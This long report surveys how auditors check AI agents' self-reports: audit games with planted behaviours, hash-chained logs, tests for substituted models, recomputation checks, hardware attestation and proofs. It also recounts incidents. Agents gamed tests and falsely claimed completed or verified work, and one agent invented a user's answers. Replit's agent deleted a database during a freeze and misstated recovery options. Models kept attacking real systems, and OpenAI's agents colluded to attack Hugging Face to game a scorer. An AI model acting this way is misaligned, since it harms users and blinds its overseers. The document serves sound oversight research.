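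Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence on its own and still not help the agent, and they give three reasons. First, agents underused their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Second, noisy results distracted them. Agents that read Petri's summaries put about a third as many questions to the model, and half of these agents spent their questions on ideas taken from the summaries. Third, agents failed to draw the right conclusion. For example, one model wrote programs that produced the expected test results without solving the problem, then presented them as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

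The tools that did best in AuditBench use only text, but they depend on options that not every provider offers, such as prefilling or text completion (prompting the model without the chat format). Without those options, an outside auditor's result would be closer to the 35.5% in the first row.

AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms, because every model has a planted behaviour and an agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. In a real audit, nine false accusations alongside a correct one would be a serious problem. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, like the false confessions described earlier, and the agents wasted time investigating those faults.

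### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Researchers planted the behaviours in all of these games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A behaviour that arose by itself during long training might be spread more widely and be harder to find, in which case the results would overstate how well white-box tools work.

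Cywiński and colleagues saw this in their own experiment. In an earlier version, they trained the secret-word and gender models almost entirely on examples related to the secret, and white-box tools were unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. After they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the tools were largely ineffective for the secret words on direct questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on these later models, so the objection applies less to their results, though they too describe their benchmarks as simplified and narrow.

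AuditBench answers the objection by varying how researchers plant the behaviour, so its results depend less on any one method. The method also affected how often audits succeeded. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is most like a model with a fault that nobody planted.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it, and an auditor could not catch them by reading a chain of thought. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might write down its plan, but it might also resist the single-example training that exposed Cedar.

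Researchers still plant behaviours because they need to know the truth to score an auditor. The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor predictions of how an audit of a real model would go. The failures are more informative. Auditors who wrongly suspect a benign model because of double negatives in a controlled game can make the same mistake with a commercial model, whose habits nobody has catalogued.

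### From hidden traits to reported events

These experiments test what a model tends to do, what it knows or what it can do. The success rates for probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles therefore apply to self-reports such as "I have no hidden objective", "I don't know the user's gender" or "I can't solve this problem". No auditor in these experiments had to decide whether an agent had sent an email or whether a server was isolated.

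An auditor can still use a trait found in this way to decide which reports to check first. For example, if a model tends to fake solutions to programming problems, the auditor should run its code on new inputs before accepting its claim that "the program works".

The lessons about auditors themselves carry over more directly, because a team checking an agent's logs can also ignore its best evidence, follow a noisy alert or mistake an unusual but harmless habit for misconduct. A fair test of such a team would include both false reports and accurate ones that look suspicious. Zhao's proposal to plant known violations in a set of records covers only the false reports.

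In one of the games, the models received an instruction in their prompts encoded in Base64, a common format, so the records would have been enough to find it. Cywiński and colleagues chose an auditor model that could not decode Base64, because otherwise the task would have been trivial. If an agent reports that it received no instructions apart from the user's question, an auditor who has the full prompt can decode the text and see that the report is false. The auditor doesn't need a probe for this, but does need to know that the prompt in the record is the one the model received.

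## Proofs that a record is unaltered and that a stated program ran

An auditor who reads a stored prompt usually has to trust the operator that nobody has edited the record since the run, and that the named model received this prompt and wrote the reply. Cryptography, statistics and special hardware can let the auditor check part of this instead.

### A three-entry hash chain

In a hash chain, software computes each new fingerprint, or hash, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are too long to work by hand. A toy rule that illustrates the principle multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

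Suppose an agent's log records that it copied 12 files, deleted 9 files and sent 1 email. The operator later wants the log to show only 3 deletions.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if the second entry is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copied 12 files | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2. Deleted 9 files | 12 × 7 + 9 = 93 | 12 × 7 + 3 = 87 |
| 3. Sent 1 email | 93 × 7 + 1 = 652, so 52 | 87 × 7 + 1 = 610, so 10 |

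If the operator changes only the 9 to a 3, the auditor recomputes the second fingerprint, gets 87, and finds 93 in the log. If the operator also replaces the 93 with 87, the third fingerprint is wrong, because it should now be 10 and the log still has 52. But the operator can replace the 52 with 10 as well. Every fingerprint then follows correctly from the one before, and the auditor can't distinguish the rebuilt chain from an original. A signature doesn't help if the operator holds the signing key, because the operator can sign the new chain.

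The auditor can detect the rebuilt chain if another party received the final fingerprint, 52, before the change. This outside copy is called a checkpoint. It protects every earlier entry, and its holder doesn't need to see the log. In the fourth-email example (state E), nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. The agent's signed log passed its checks, but Zhao points out that those checks couldn't rule out a rewritten chain.

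The toy rule is easy to cheat. An operator who changed the third entry from 1 email to 43 would get 52 again, because 87 × 7 + 43 is 652. Cryptographers design functions like SHA-256 so that nobody can find such a match in practice.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the other party received it. An operator that sends one every midnight can still rewrite the afternoon's entries at eleven in the evening. Dai and colleagues kept a log outside the harness and had a public timestamping service stamp its latest fingerprint. A small program also copied the harness's own record as the harness wrote it, so that later edits would show.

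The outside log also has to be out of the agent's reach. In the 84 runs with rules fixed in advance, the researchers confined each run to a network whose only exit was the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded. The log needed only modest storage, about 1.08 times the size of the records it checked. It actually took up 2.78 times their size because the researchers saved every version of files that two harnesses kept rewriting.

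A dishonest operator may know how the auditor compares the two accounts. To test that case, Dai and colleagues gave a language model the comparison rules and the log, and asked it to slip invented entries into 50 records in each of two rounds. The original check caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

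### Asking a service which model it runs

An auditor can have an unaltered transcript and still not know which model wrote it. Many companies use models through another firm's service, which might secretly run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. If so, the auditor can learn little about the agent's reports from evaluations of the advertised model.

Auditors can't verify which model is running by asking it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked several open models to identify themselves. The answers identified the model's family and developer, but gave its size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction stating that the model was Meta's LLaMA made answers about the family much less reliable too.

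Comparing outputs also has limits. Quantization, a common way to save money, stores a model's weights with fewer digits. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. The models' scores on standard tests also barely differed. A statistical test on whole replies could detect quantization in a larger model, but did no better than chance once the service sent only a fifth of requests to the quantized version.

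Swapping in a different model is easier to detect. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the fact that models differ in which answers they give most often when asked to pick a random number, letter or colour. The test asks the suspect service five such questions, 50 times each, and compares the answers with 1,000 answers per question from a trusted service, usually the developer's own.

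For each question, the test measures how far the two sets of answers differ and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both services answer in the same way. It combines the p-values of the J questions as follows:

T = (1/J) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)]

combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

A small p-value adds a very large term to the sum, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If four questions each have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.001, T is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005, so the auditor would reject the service's claim at the usual threshold of 0.05.

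Miao and colleagues used 16 current models to test 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute. For four advertised models they examined more closely, the test was correct in over 99.5% of audits, averaged over one honest service and 15 substitutes. A false-alarm rate of 5% on the honest service would lower that average by only 0.3 percentage points, so the average is weak evidence about false alarms. The pairings were also between separately released models, so the result doesn't contradict the poor detection of quantized copies.

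A rejection shows that the two services behave differently, but the cause can be a changed system prompt or setting rather than a different model. A service that recognizes the five questions could send them to the advertised model and everything else to the cheap one. When the suspect is the developer itself, the auditor may have no trusted service to compare it with.

### Recomputing part of the work

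An auditor who has the model's weights can run a finished reply through the model again. This is faster than generating the reply, because the model can process all the words at once instead of one by one. The results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and different chips or software add them in different orders. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with randomness switched off, and never got exactly the same outputs.

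*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) tolerates the rounding by comparing only the largest activations, which rounding affects least. While the model generates text, the provider saves a compact code for the 128 largest activations in the last layer every 32 tokens. The auditor recomputes these activations, and the check fails if more than 38 differ in the power of two used to store them.

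In the tests across different chips and software, honest runs differed in at most 28 values. Runs with a different model differed in at least 125, and runs with a hidden change to the prompt differed in at least 67, even when the change only added a short instruction to praise tacos. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues expect smaller changes to the prompt or the weights to be much harder to detect.

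*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained with the help of computers that the project did not control. The paper reports that the TOPLOC check can run up to 100 times faster than the original generation. The project rewarded valid work and penalized invalid work. Providers don't know which batches the project will check, so the project can save effort by checking a random sample.

This kind of check cannot show that the model wrote the self-report attributed to it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could write any text, run the correct model over it, and save valid codes. An operator could therefore type "I did not use that file" into a transcript, and the check would confirm only that the model had processed the sentence.

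To close the gap, the auditor also has to repeat the random choice of each word. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds random noise, which a starting number called the seed determines, and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can generate the same noise. In Token-DiFR, the method that Karvonen and colleagues propose for this, the auditor computes for each position

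gap = (ℓ[a] + T × g[a]) − (ℓ[p] + T × g[p])

Here a is the token the auditor's copy would pick and p is the token the provider reported. For each token, ℓ is the model's score and g is the noise. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. If the two tokens are the same, the gap is zero. If the auditor's token totals 5.4 and the provider's totals 5.3, rounding could explain the gap, but it probably couldn't if the provider's token totaled 1.3. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from runs known to be genuine.

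Over 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest. A sentence inserted later should therefore produce large gaps, although the published tests covered wrong settings and software faults, not insertions. Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations. It needs far fewer tokens and no seed, but it has the same limitation as TOPLOC. The table gives detection scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with false alarms limited to 1%.

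| Test | What the auditor needs | Reported result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-choice questions | The suspect service and a trusted one | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four advertised models | $0.003–0.048 per audit, plus $0.06–0.96 once per reference |
| TOPLOC | Weights, prompt, reply, codes saved by the provider | No errors in the tests | Provider: 8 bytes and 0.26 milliseconds per token. Auditor: 81 milliseconds per check |
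| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt, reply, sampling method, seed | Above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization, from 300 tokens | Provider: nothing extra. Auditor: one pass over the text |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, prompt, reply, activations saved by the provider | Above 0.999 for 4-bit quantization, from 2 tokens | Provider: about 0.3–7 bytes per token to detect a subtler change |

Token-DiFR needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes, such as lower precision in the model's working memory. An auditor with a single short message may therefore have too little text to detect such a change, though a long agent run would usually provide enough. Token-DiFR also could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 in one of the three models when the honest runs came from several kinds of chip.

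The larger obstacle is access to the weights, which outsiders have only for openly released models. For a closed model, the developer would have to run the check or let the auditor run it on a secured machine. The provider also has to store the random seeds. Requests run with randomness switched off need no seed, but a dishonest provider could then behave well only on those requests.

### Trusted hardware and the signed quote

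A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner. It lets an auditor check a program on a computer that somebody else controls, without a copy of the weights. The check, called remote attestation, usually has four steps:

1. As the protected area loads the program, the chip computes a hash of it. This hash is the measurement. It can also cover the file that holds the model's weights.
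2. The auditor picks a fresh random number and sends it to the machine.
3. The chip signs a short message, the quote, that contains the measurement and the auditor's number. It uses a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the number is the one they sent, and compares the measurement with a published value for the approved program.

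The random number stops the operator from reusing an old quote. Without it, the operator could run the approved program once, save the quote, switch to another program and show the saved quote to every auditor. The quote should also contain the key that encrypts the auditor's connection. If it doesn't, the operator could get a valid quote from one machine and answer the auditor's questions from another.

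The published value is necessary because a measurement is only a string of digits, and the auditor has to know which program produces it, ideally by building the program from public source code and getting the same hash. Cai and colleagues say this requires open-source software and a way to distribute or verify model hashes. The weights can stay secret, because if an auditor has tested a closed model with a certain hash, a later quote with the same hash shows that the service is running the version they tested.

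The protection slows the model only slightly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With a single user, the protected version produced 99 tokens per second instead of 117, a loss of about 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use, the loss was under 3%. The delay before the first token rose by 9% to 16%. Cai and colleagues see adoption as the main barrier, because providers have to install suitable hardware and choose to offer attestation.

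Attestation moves the auditor's trust from the operator to the hardware manufacturer. If the manufacturer certifies a key it shouldn't, or somebody extracts a key from a chip, whoever holds the key can sign quotes for programs that never ran. This is a particular concern in an audit because the operator often has the chip in its own building and can attack it physically. Even if the measurement is correct, the approved program may have a security hole that lets an attacker change what it does after the chip has measured it.

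### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without disclosing them. The provider can then prove that it knows weights matching the commitment and that the model with those weights produces a given output from a given input. The auditor checks the proof mathematically, without needing to see the weights, rely on a trusted chip or trust the provider to be honest.

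Software usually makes such a proof by translating the model into a very long list of simple arithmetic steps and proving that every step is correct. Ong and colleagues say that the translation restricts which operations a model can use, reduces the quality of its answers, and rules out the fast software that providers normally run. If a provider runs the proof on the translated model but serves customers the original, the proof does not cover the answers those customers receive.

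The proofs are also very slow. Karvonen and colleagues report that ZKTorch, a system published in 2025, takes about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. At that rate, a five-token sentence such as "I ran the tests." would take more than three and a half hours. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 986 seconds plus another 803 seconds for one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. Karvonen and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to produce the proof, but Ong and colleagues describe it as the time to check the proof, which would mean that the auditor does that computation instead of the provider.

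Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM would take about 23 days for the first step and 18 days for the second on a reply of 2,000 tokens. They multiply the time for one pass by the number of tokens, so a system that proves many tokens together could be much faster. Even so, routine proofs look impractical at these speeds for an agent that writes thousands of tokens an hour. They may suit a single disputed answer from a small model if the auditor can wait.

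### A valid proof of a false statement

Suppose an agent reports "the backup exists" after a tool returned "backup complete". The operator provides an unbroken hash chain with an outside checkpoint, an attestation quote for the published harness, and a proof that the stated model wrote the sentence from the stated input. All of this evidence can be valid even if the tool returned an old message and the backup folder is empty. The proofs show that the model received "backup complete" and that nobody has changed the record since. The auditor has to check the disk to find out whether the message was true.

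A proof of inference would also have succeeded when Dai and colleagues fed the model false test results, because the right model did process that input. An auditor would still have needed the test program's exit code.

Proofs about a program also don't reveal actions that the program failed to record. A quote could confirm that a machine was running an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, the harness that rejects some tool calls without saving them, and its records would still lack those calls. Attestation would still help an auditor, who could read the exact code that ran and discover that it discards them. But a quote covers only one machine, so in state E, a perfect quote from the agent's server would not show whether a person or a second program had used the same account to send the fourth email.

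Operators can narrow the gap by applying the same techniques to the systems around the agent. For example, a mail gateway could run an attested program and regularly send checkpoints of its log to another party. An auditor would then have strong evidence that the gateway accepted a certain email at a certain time, but would still need to establish that no email could leave by another route.

The proofs also make a false report easier to explain. If the reported backup does not exist but all the proofs are valid, the auditor can largely rule out an edited transcript or a substituted model. The likely explanations are then that a tool returned a wrong result, somebody later deleted the backup, or the model misreported what it had read. The auditor can usually check the transcript for the last of these.

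## Self-reports of real systems checked against records

Users and researchers have caught false self-reports in real systems with much simpler evidence than cryptographic proofs, such as a list of the model's tools, a stored transcript or a backup that turned out to work.

### Code that never ran

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, described its tests of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it still claimed to have run programs. In some conversations it said it had run them on its own laptop, outside the chat. When a user asked for a large prime number, o3 gave a number and described a program it claimed to have used to check it. The number was divisible by 3, which o3 attributed to a copying error.

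People wrote some of the test conversations, and an AI agent produced many more by pressing o3 about what it had done. Transluce then used a language model to sort the transcripts by the kind of false claim they contained. The testers were looking for this behaviour, so the number of false claims they collected doesn't show how often ordinary users would have encountered one. The claims were easy to refute because a model without a code tool can't have run a program.

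Transluce suggested two possible explanations for o3's false accounts. Training that rewards only correct answers may give a model little reason to admit what it cannot do. OpenAI's software also removed o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asked how the model had reached its previous answer, it no longer had that reasoning and may have made up a plausible account. The testers couldn't test either explanation directly because they could not see the hidden reasoning or the training data.

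OpenAI found a related pattern when it asked o3 about public figures. The model made more claims than its predecessor, o1, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI has since replaced o3 with newer models.

### Claims of success in real coding sessions

Newer agents usually have tools, so an auditor has to check whether the agent used them in a particular run. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, did this for about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some were Transluce's own, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers.

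Claude Opus 5 checked each transcript for overselling, which Transluce defines as a message that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence showed. It listed the agent's claims and searched the transcript for the tool output relevant to each. It counted a claim as overselling if the output contradicted it or if the agent reported a check it had never made. It did not count gaps that the agent disclosed in the same message. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then argued against Claude Opus 5's judgment in every session marked as severe.

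The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively. The 34.7% rate is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found, although they counted reports and Transluce counted sessions. Because the rates from Transluce's two sources differ sixfold, either could be a poor estimate for another company's agents.

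Some of the oversold claims were probably true. One agent added a link to a website's menu, saw the new version go live, and listed the link under "Verified working". The page was behind a login that the agent could not pass, so it had never seen the link. An auditor would call this claim unsupported by the transcript and could check it by logging in.

Other claims had no basis. One agent was supposed to interview its user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions failed and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question, saved the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled, and presented them to the user as the user's own. The user asked where the answers had come from. An auditor can detect this invention from the transcript alone, because it contains the empty answers.

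Rates for individual models ranged from 17.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.2% for Haiku 4.5, but Transluce had only 46 sessions with Opus 4.7 and 37 with Haiku 4.5. It warns against comparing any of the models because developers gave them different tasks. It also found omissions harder to detect than false statements, since the judge had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing. Without the full code, Transluce could not always tell how much a skipped test mattered.

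### An AI companion's account of itself

Lita, a chat companion, made claims about itself that no coding transcript could settle, including that its conversations with people were changing it. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, built Lita and ran it for about a month with nine of their colleagues. They then audited its self-description in five steps:

1. Turn the self-description into separate claims that people can judge.
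2. Decide what evidence would establish each claim, and where that evidence is.
3. Compare each claim with users' ratings, the logs of what the agent wrote to memory, and the source code.
4. If part of the software never ran, replay the stored data through a repaired version to see what it would have done. This step is optional.
5. Report each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, with a reason for every unresolved one.

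"Unresolved" is broader than "undecidable", because it also covers claims that nobody has checked.

Lita had three long-term memory stores. One held facts about each user, another held observations about each user's habits, and the third held first-person notes about Lita itself. In the last two, the software was meant to compare each new entry with the stored ones and, if it found a similar entry, raise the old entry's confidence level instead of adding the new one.

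The comparison never succeeded. It split entries into words at the spaces and required at least three words in common, but the entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words. Each entry therefore counted as one word, and all 586 entries written to these two stores kept their starting confidence of 0.3. A weekly step that should have condensed Lita's notes about itself also never ran, because nothing in the deployed program called it.

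When a store was full, the software was supposed to delete the entry with the lowest confidence. Since every entry had the same confidence, it deleted the oldest. Lita kept 12 of its 61 observations about the person who talked to it most, and 10 of 15 about the person who talked to it least.

Ikeda and Ishikawa report on ten claims: seven statements drawn from Lita's notes about itself and three questionnaire items about its memory and understanding. The table gives the average ratings, as a percentage of the scale, for the six claims they discuss individually.

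| Claim | Users' view | What the records showed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72.2% | Words about sound in 18.2% of the messages Lita initiated and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| Lita remembered past conversations | 66.7% | All 253 facts kept, 39 of them retrieved more than once | Supported |
| Lita understood my interests | 50.0% | 73.6% of observations discarded, none ever strengthened | Designed mechanism contradicted, claim unresolved |
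| Lita is changing through its conversations | 1 of 9 agreed | The step meant to make changes last never ran | Designed mechanism contradicted, claim unresolved |
| Lita finds meaning in small things | 80.6% | Not audited | Unresolved |
| Lita understood me | 24.1% | No record covers such a broad claim | Unresolved |

The other four claims were also unaudited and therefore unresolved. In total, the records supported two claims, left eight unresolved, and contradicted none outright. The memory software's failure did not refute Lita's claim to understand its users' interests, because the program still passed the surviving 26.4% of observations to the model.

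The replay was also inconclusive. A language model judged that 25.5% of Lita's notes about itself added nothing to an earlier note, but the figure was 0.5% under a stricter definition of a duplicate. Two people who labelled 100 pairs of notes using the looser definition agreed on only 58, about what chance would produce. Judging whether repaired software would have justified Lita's claim to have changed requires a distinction that the two people could not make consistently.

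Converting the self-description into claims also altered it. Thirty-three notes, each about a small change, became one sweeping sentence about changing through conversations, which Lita never wrote. An auditor should therefore keep the agent's original words next to the version that users rate.

The audit was internal and very small, and because the questionnaire was anonymous, Ikeda and Ishikawa could not link a person's ratings to that person's logs. The audit still shows which access mattered. Users could ask Lita to list its current memories, but not those it had discarded. The builders had the logs and the code, yet they did not discover that the memory software had failed until about four months after they approved the seven statements.

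### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 an AI agent from Replit deleted the production database, which held the live data, of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was using the agent to build an application. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent's admission that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, so the agent's account is not the only evidence that it happened.

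Lemkin then asked about recovery. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that the agent told him it had destroyed all versions of his database and that Replit could not roll back a database. Both statements were wrong, because the rollback worked, according to the same post. Fortune (2025) also reports that he recovered the data, but says he did so manually.

The Stack found that Replit's documentation already contradicted the first statement, because it described rollback as covering "any database changes". The documentation could not show whether a usable copy of this database still existed. Lemkin's successful recovery showed that one did, as did Masad's statement that the company had backups, but only the recovery was a direct test.

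This evidence doesn't show why the agent gave a false answer. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought it had either made the answer up or not known about the recovery options. The agent's remark about its "error in judgment" doesn't help either, because it is another self-report about its reasons. To investigate further, an auditor would want to see what the agent had read about rollback before it answered.

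A rollback could have destroyed some of that evidence. According to the documentation, a rollback also reverts the "AI conversation context", which may include the messages containing the agent's claims. An auditor in a similar case should copy the conversation before anyone restores the system.

A false report can also spread beyond the person who receives it. The California Insider article that included Masad's statement about backups also described Lemkin as having "no ability to roll back the changes".

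### Models that were told they were offline

Replit's agent misdescribed its environment to a user. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses incidents in which testers gave the models a false description of the environment. In the tests, a model had to find a piece of text hidden on another machine in a fictional setting. The prompt included the false statement that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In six runs, models gained access to the real systems of three organizations.

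Anthropic describes what each model took its surroundings to be, based on the reasoning in its transcripts:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It continued in all four.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then talked itself out of the idea that it was online. Its grounds were that it did not recognize the bodies vouching for the security of its connections, and that the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging.
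- An unreleased research model assumed that everything it reached was simulated. Later it found that one machine belonged to a cloud account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Questioning Mythos 5 or reading its activations might have revealed only its false belief, as with the wrongly deleted file. To learn whether the environment was isolated, the auditor would have needed the network settings or a log of outside connections. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the faulty configuration, and that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

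Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 stored runs after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It began the search on 23 July 2026 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had been in Anthropic's files for about three months.

Effects outside the test confirmed that the environment was real. Mythos 5 had published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry's security systems removed it. By the time of its disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, neither of which had noticed the activity, and was still trying to contact the third. An absence of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a test environment is isolated. Anthropic does not report comparing its transcripts with the organizations'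 logs, which could show activity missing from the transcripts.

The six runs also do not measure how often the prompt was wrong. Its statement about internet access was false in every run that included it on a connected machine, whether or not the model discovered the connection, and Anthropic does not report how many such runs there were.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models were mistaken about where they were. That explanation fits the research model better than Opus 4.7, which continued after recognizing that its target was real. Anthropic said it would publish one redacted transcript. It was also discussing a review in which METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, would have access to all the transcripts and be able to query the relevant models.

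### Why incidents do not give a rate

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. It found both in 25 cases. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter's summary of METR's research, describes an agent that faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was finished.

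The list depends heavily on which organizations looked for cases and which published them. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Companies supplied two anonymously. The remaining 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. Counting the public cases by developer would therefore mostly measure how much each company discloses.

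METR also notes that no agent on the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered his or her notes, which suggests that current models would find it much harder to disable or fool them.

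Counts of known incidents can rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose users notice 40 of one agent's 100 clumsy false reports, but only 20 of another's 400 convincing ones. A list of incidents would contain twice as many cases for the first agent, although the second made four times as many false reports.

The same problem affects much larger collections. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. This percentage is a poor guide to how often agents' reports are misleading, because it is a share of objections and excludes cases where the developer believed a false report or quietly fixed the code. Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting grew as a share of episodes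 while the overall rate of episodes fell. Agents may have misreported more often, or they may have made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

Researchers can estimate a rate if they check every session in a defined set, whether or not anyone complained, as Transluce did. The rate describes only that set, and the developers in SWE-chat had chosen to share their sessions. Personal experience is even less representative. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents overselling their work, but notes that running them on very hard tasks with hard-to-check results probably makes such behaviour more common and more visible.

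Individual incidents are still valuable because they show that a failure can happen outside an experiment. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects cases from public sources because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in practice. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically. It also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, which Transluce could not do when it tried to explain o3's invented programs.

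## The 2026 investigation of OpenAI's agents: what outside investigators could and could not see

Outside researchers were soon able to carry out part of such an investigation. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a hidden text. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them began communicating on an improvised message board. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the program that would score them. From 11 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for clues about the scoring. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

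*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators learned about the incident in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The investigators wanted to know what the agents did, what they believed about their surroundings and why they joined the attack.

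### The terms of access

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

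They received:

- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited chains of thought
- a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up over 70,000 messages and files
- conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers
- about $400,000 worth of model use, mainly of GPT-5.6 Sol, which they needed to read the data

They lacked:

- the main model, an unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved
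- direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request each dataset
- exact times for most of the agents' actions
- events outside the agreed dates, including message boards that agents had used in training since May and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July
- anything outside the seven questions, such as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards

The investigators had less than black-box access to the main model, because they could not query it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. But the investigators did have the transcripts of the original runs, which neither black-box nor white-box access provides.

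Transcripts show what the agents did better than they show why. The investigators did not have access to the model, so they could not restart an agent just before it joined the attack, change one thing it had read, and see whether it still joined. They could only read the reasons the agents had written down. They had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 cases and an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. Even accurate labels would cover only stated reasons, and the experiments with planted hints show that models often leave out what influenced them.

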